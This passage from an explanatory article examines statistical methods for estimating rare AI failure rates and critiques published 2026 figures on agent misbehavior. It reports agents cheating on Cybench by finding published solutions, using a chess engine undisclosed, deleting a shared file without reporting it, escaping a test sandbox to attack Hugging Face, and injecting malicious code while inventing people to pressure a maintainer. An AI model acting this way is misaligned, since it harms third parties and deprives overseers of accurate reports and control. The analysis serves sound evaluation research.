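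Liu and colleagues also reran Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt, and report that its average estimate was 35% too high, compared with 1% to 4% for their own best versions. These percentages are uncertain because the reference rate came from about 1 million ordinary stories, of which only 13 were toxic, so it could be off by half in either direction. The variation between runs is more informative. Across 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the standard deviation of the estimates was 1.6 times the true rate for Liu and colleagues' best version and 3 times for Angell and colleagues' method. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would give about 2.4 times. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling was therefore less precise than ordinary sampling on this prompt, though Liu and colleagues were testing a rival method and the model was tiny.

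They repeated the comparison with harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate. Across three categories of request, their method had errors of 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. The true rates ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, so ordinary sampling would have worked too.

The splitting method had its clearest advantage when the definition of a failure changed. Liu and colleagues generated toxic stories under a strict threshold, then reused the same samples under a lower one, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Most versions of the splitting method gave estimates within 3% of the true rate. Reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because the model variant had learned to produce only stories that met the original definition. A developer who lowered Bloom's cutoff from 7 to 5 would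 have the same problem when reusing samples from a specialized variant.

Physicists have long used related techniques to study rare molecular events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts one that repeatedly cuts a reply at a random point, regenerates the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version according to its score. Running this with several strengths of bias toward the rare event and combining the results gives an estimate for the unbiased model. The paper uses the method to estimate how often a story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on the events they studied, it produced no hits for those with a true probability below about 1 in 100,000, because small edits rarely lead to failures that are very different from the starting reply.

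### What a tester needs

Some of these methods require the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model (unrelated to importance weights). Companies rarely share model weights with outsiders.

| Method | What the rate covers | Access needed | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the worst queries (Jones and colleagues) | The worst queries in a distribution | Token probabilities, or hundreds of replies per query | Separate sets of up to 90,000 queries |
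| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | One prompt | Model weights | 10,000 ordinary replies per prompt |
| Importance sampling (Yang and colleagues) | One prompt | Model weights | Independent reference rates down to one in a billion, on small models |
| Splitting replies (Liu and colleagues) | One prompt | Ability to continue partial replies; activations for the best version | 10,000 to 1 million ordinary replies per prompt |
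| Splitting activations (Parulekar and Liu) | A defined distribution of inputs | Activations | Known rates on models of up to four layers |
| Splitting prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | An artificial distribution of prompts | Prompts and replies only | Direct sampling in four setups |

An outside tester without special access can use only splitting over prompts or extrapolation from a fitted line with repeated sampling. Either method gives a deployment rate only if the prompts are a fair sample of real use.

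The developer has its own model's weights, so it could apply importance sampling to whole conversations. Given the same conversation so far, the auditor is equally likely to send a particular message whichever model wrote the replies. The auditor's messages therefore cancel out of the importance weight, leaving the product of the ratios for the target model's replies. Angell and colleagues give the formula but tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. A five-turn conversation has several times as many tokens as a single reply, and an agent task can have thousands of times as many, so unstable weights are likely to be a much bigger problem there.

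## Reading published percentages

Readers of a safety report can rarely rerun its tests, so they depend on what the publisher says about each percentage. Four figures from 2026, all about AI agents that cheated or went beyond their instructions, show how much a publisher can leave unexplained. None comes from a Bloom audit, but the same questions apply to Bloom's percentages.

### A cheating rate of 0.8%

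The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of 20 models, at 0.8%.

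Gray Swan defines the score as "Share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios." It calculates a rate for each scenario and averages the 25 rates. In the news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) writes instead that Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, which is impossible because one scenario out of 25 is 4%.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. Some scenarios probably have several variants, which would put the total above the 125 runs that one variant per scenario would give. With 125 runs, every score would be a multiple of 0.8%, but GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%.

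For an average of 0.8%, the 25 scenario rates must add up to about 20 percentage points. Very different results would produce that sum:

| Possible result | Runs with cheating | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario with 5 runs had one case | 1 | Possibly a single piece of bad luck |
| One scenario with 20 runs had four cases, all in the same variant | 4 | A trigger that the developer can reproduce |
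| Four scenarios with 20 runs each had one case apiece | 4 | A low rate of cheating across many situations |

Because the average weights every scenario equally, one case in a scenario with five runs counts as much as four cases in a scenario with 20 runs.

The published interval for another model gives an idea of how precise GPT-6.2 Astra's score is. Faisal reports a score of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about as wide as the interval from 140 independent runs would be. If GPT-6.2 Astra's score is also equivalent to a result from about 140 runs, it corresponds to roughly one case in 140, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.02% to 3.9%.

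Even that range may be too narrow for a claim about agents' tasks in general, since 25 scenarios are a small sample of the tasks an agent might receive. The simplest case is five runs of each scenario and one case of cheating. If half the variation lies between scenarios (ρ = 0.5), the upper end is then 8.2% under the beta-binomial model used earlier.

The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is far larger than this uncertainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and no plausible interval would bring it near the leaders. The order at the top is much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% is about six cases in 140, compared with Astra's one. If the two models cheated equally often, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. Comparing them scenario by scenario could be more precise, since both models faced the same tasks.

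### Nine runs out of 43

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a count instead of a percentage. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs, out of 122, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

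One of the 10 runs used GPT-5.6 Sol and the other nine used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The rate depends on which runs go in the denominator:

| Runs counted | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

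The evidence that Mythos 5 did this more often than Sol is fairly good. If the two had the same rate, there would be less than a 2% chance that Sol accounted for at most one of the ten runs. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because each of the five models had only about nine runs. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 7% chance of showing no misbehavior in nine runs.

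The 20.9% applies to a narrow set of conditions. Every run involved the same kind of hacking task. AISI ran the agents with internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to see the most the models could do. The agents had no instructions to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. Some agents misbehaved even with correct prompts, so the fault does not fully explain the misbehavior. Separate counts for the faulty and correct prompts would show how much the fault contributed.

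The interval of 10% to 36% also assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering its accounts and files to other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used them. Misbehavior in one run made misbehavior in others more likely, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval. The rate also depends on how many agents share the same internet, because later agents may find what earlier ones left.

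Two other factors raise the observed share. AISI stopped the evaluation because of the misbehavior, and a count that ends when something goes wrong tends to overstate the rate. The evaluation also attracted attention because of the misbehavior, so estimating a rate from it is like estimating one from whichever of ten seeds produced the most flags. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations, and if those turn out clean, a rate over all of its tests with open internet access would be lower.

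A denominator can also include too many cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the scan mentioned earlier, which found four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. All four occurred in misconfigured tests from a single outside partner. Most of the other transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so including them makes the behavior look much rarer than it is when a model has the chance.

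eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulation runs with Mythos 5 and about 30% with its successor, Mythos 5.1. The 80% is far above AISI's interval for Mythos 5, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the setups were different. If Anthropic built its simulations around the situations that had gone wrong, we would expect a higher rate. The fall from 80% to 30% is more informative than either figure alone, as long as both models faced the same simulations.

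### Three rates for one benchmark

Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles, each of which hides a piece of text called a flag. Three audits have found very different rates of cheating on it. NIST found cheating in about 0.3% of logs. The Meerkat study, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). *Every Model Cheats*, by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), found it in 78 of 210 successful runs (37.1%).

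Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models the same 23 puzzles of medium difficulty. The models could search the web, where people have published solutions to many such puzzles. Looking for a published solution or reading the flag from the test's own files counted as cheating. Each model tried each puzzle three times, once with no rule against cheating, once with a plain rule, and once with a severe warning that the test was monitored and that cheating meant automatic failure.

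| Measure | No rule | Plain rule | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes that involved cheating ÷ all passes | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 11 of 185 (5.9%) |
| Passes that involved cheating ÷ all runs | 78 of 506 (15.4%) | 30 of 483 (6.2%) | 11 of 506 (2.2%) |
| Runs with any attempt to cheat ÷ all runs | 167 of 506 (33.0%) | 90 of 483 (18.6%) | 43 of 506 (8.5%) |
| Models that tried to cheat at least once | 21 of 22 | 20 of 21 | 16 of 22 |

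(The plain-rule column has fewer runs because one model, Grok 4.20, mostly stopped without attempting the puzzles, and Kouremetis and colleagues excluded it.)

**The denominator** explains little of the gap between the new figure and the older ones. Meerkat's 3.4% and the new 37.1% are both shares of successful runs, so the 11-fold difference between them has other causes. NIST's 0.3% is a share of all logs. The comparable new figure is 15.4%, or 33.0% if failed attempts count, which is still 50 to 110 times as high. The denominator matters more between the two older figures. If 41.5% of the runs Meerkat drew on were successful, as in the new study without a rule, its 3.4% of successful runs would be 1.4% of all runs, which is about 5 times NIST's figure instead of 11 times.

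**The models** explain some of the difference. Without a rule, the cheating share ranged from 8 of 10 passes for GPT-5.4 to 1 of 10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0 of 2 for Qwen3 Coder Next. The five models with the lowest shares cheated on 8 of their 47 passes, or 17%, so an audit of only those five would still have found five times Meerkat's rate. Older models may have cheated less than any of these, but the new study didn't test them.

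**The definitions of cheating** differ in two ways. The new study counts attempts to read the flag from the test's own files, which Meerkat did not. This has little effect, because only 6 of the 167 runs with cheating involved no web search. Even if all six had passed, no longer counting them as cheating would lower the rate only from 37.1% to 34.3%. The second difference, in how web searches are counted, could matter more. Kouremetis and colleagues flag a search if its wording shows that the agent was looking for the particular puzzle or contest, while Meerkat required a confirmed download of a solution. Some of the 78 agents may have searched, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle themselves.

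The detection method also affects the count. Kouremetis and colleagues began with a single AI judge and found that it missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, while the average run had about 111. They added a program that searches for suspicious commands and queries, had the judge reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and gave the remaining disagreements to a person. They did not measure the final process's sensitivity or specificity, so nobody can correct the 37.1% for its errors. A false-alarm rate of 1% or 2% would hardly change a figure that high, but a rate of 0.3% could produce all of NIST's figure.

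The instructions had the largest measured effect. The same models' cheating rate on the same puzzles fell from 37.1% to 5.9% (11 of 185 runs) when they received the severe warning. The interval for the lower rate is about 3% to 10%, and the interval for Meerkat's 16 of 464 is 2% to 5.5%, so the two rates could be the same. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already include rules against cheating by default. If the runs that Meerkat audited included such rules, this could explain most of the gap between Meerkat's rate and the 37.1%. But the warning also told the models that someone was monitoring them, so the 5.9% may not describe how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

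The choice of tasks can have a similarly large effect on the percentage. Kouremetis and colleagues cite METR's finding that models cheated in 0.7% of runs on its general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on its research engineering tasks.

The 37.1% can also mislead readers about how much cheating inflated scores, because models could apparently solve some of the puzzles they cheated on. Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated scores by up to five times, because GPT-5.4 passed 10 puzzles without a rule and only two of those passes were clean. But GPT-5.4 solved nine puzzles cleanly under the plain rule and seven under the severe warning, so it could evidently solve most of the puzzles it had cheated on. Across all the models, clean solves rose from 132 without a rule to 174 with the severe warning. The share of puzzles passed without a rule (41.5%) is therefore about 1.2 times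 the share the models could solve honestly (34.4%), not 1.6 times, as the clean passes without a rule (26.1%) would suggest. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination only once and warn that a model's result can change by about four puzzles out of 23 by chance, so figures for single models are rough.

### Zero percent of cases

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their closed environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what appears to be the same test, in which models must decline to exploit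 a planted target during difficult ExploitGym problems.

The announcement doesn't give the number of runs, and the meaning of 0% depends on it. The 95% upper bound on the rate is 11% after 25 clean runs, 3% after 100, and 0.3% after 1,000. Sol must have had at least 21 runs, because no smaller number can produce a share that rounds to 48%. If Astra also had only 21 runs, the upper bound on its rate would be 13%, despite the reported 0%.

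Even in that worst case, the improvement from Sol to Astra is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 10 of 42 runs went beyond the target and the two models were equally likely to do it, all 10 would come from Sol less than one time in 1,000. It is unclear how far the improvement extends beyond this test. OpenAI based the test on a failure it already knew about, so it could have fixed that failure before release without changing how Astra behaves in unfamiliar situations.

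In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which a model learns that it is being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in 20 of 20 runs and never disclosed it in its final answer. Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and Astra used the engine in none of five runs. With only five runs, the true rate could be as high as 45%, but that is still far below 100%. Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. On that reading, the 100% measures how Astra interpreted a phrase as much as how willing it is to cheat.

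Some statements about rare misbehavior don't include a percentage. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. "Very unlikely" here expresses confidence in a claim about the model, and readers can't convert it into a number of failures per million conversations. The report separately covers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic expects the harm from unknown cases of this kind to be low, but lists as a limitation that they may be harder to find and more harmful than it believes. A model with this kind of misalignment would resemble model A, whose failures all come from a few scenarios that a test can easily miss.

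Outside review can strengthen such a claim, depending on what the reviewers could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says that it changed none of its own conclusions. Reviewers who have only a report can check whether its argument holds together, but they can't reread the transcripts, look for cases the judge missed, or confirm a count. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has agreed to give some METR staff much wider access.

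### What a report has to state

A percentage is interpretable only if the report also gives:

- **The unit and the averaging.** Gray Swan's 0.8% is a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios, and a news report turned it into a share of scenarios.
- **The counts behind it**, including the numbers of scenarios, variants and repeats. OpenAI's 0% could be compatible with a true rate of 13% or 0.3%, depending on the number of runs.
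- **An interval that allows for related runs.** AISI's agents reused one another's accounts and files, so the interval for 9 of 43 is too narrow.
- **The conditions**, such as the tools, safeguards and instructions. A warning cut cheating on Cybench from 37.1% of passes to 5.9%.
- **The definition of the behavior and the way the testers detected it.** On Cybench, one audit counted a suspicious search as cheating, while another required a confirmed download.
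- **How the testers chose the situations.** OpenAI modeled its test on a known failure, and AISI's figure comes from an evaluation that drew attention because it went wrong.
- **What any outside reviewer saw.** METR's review of Anthropic's report covered the argument and not the transcripts.
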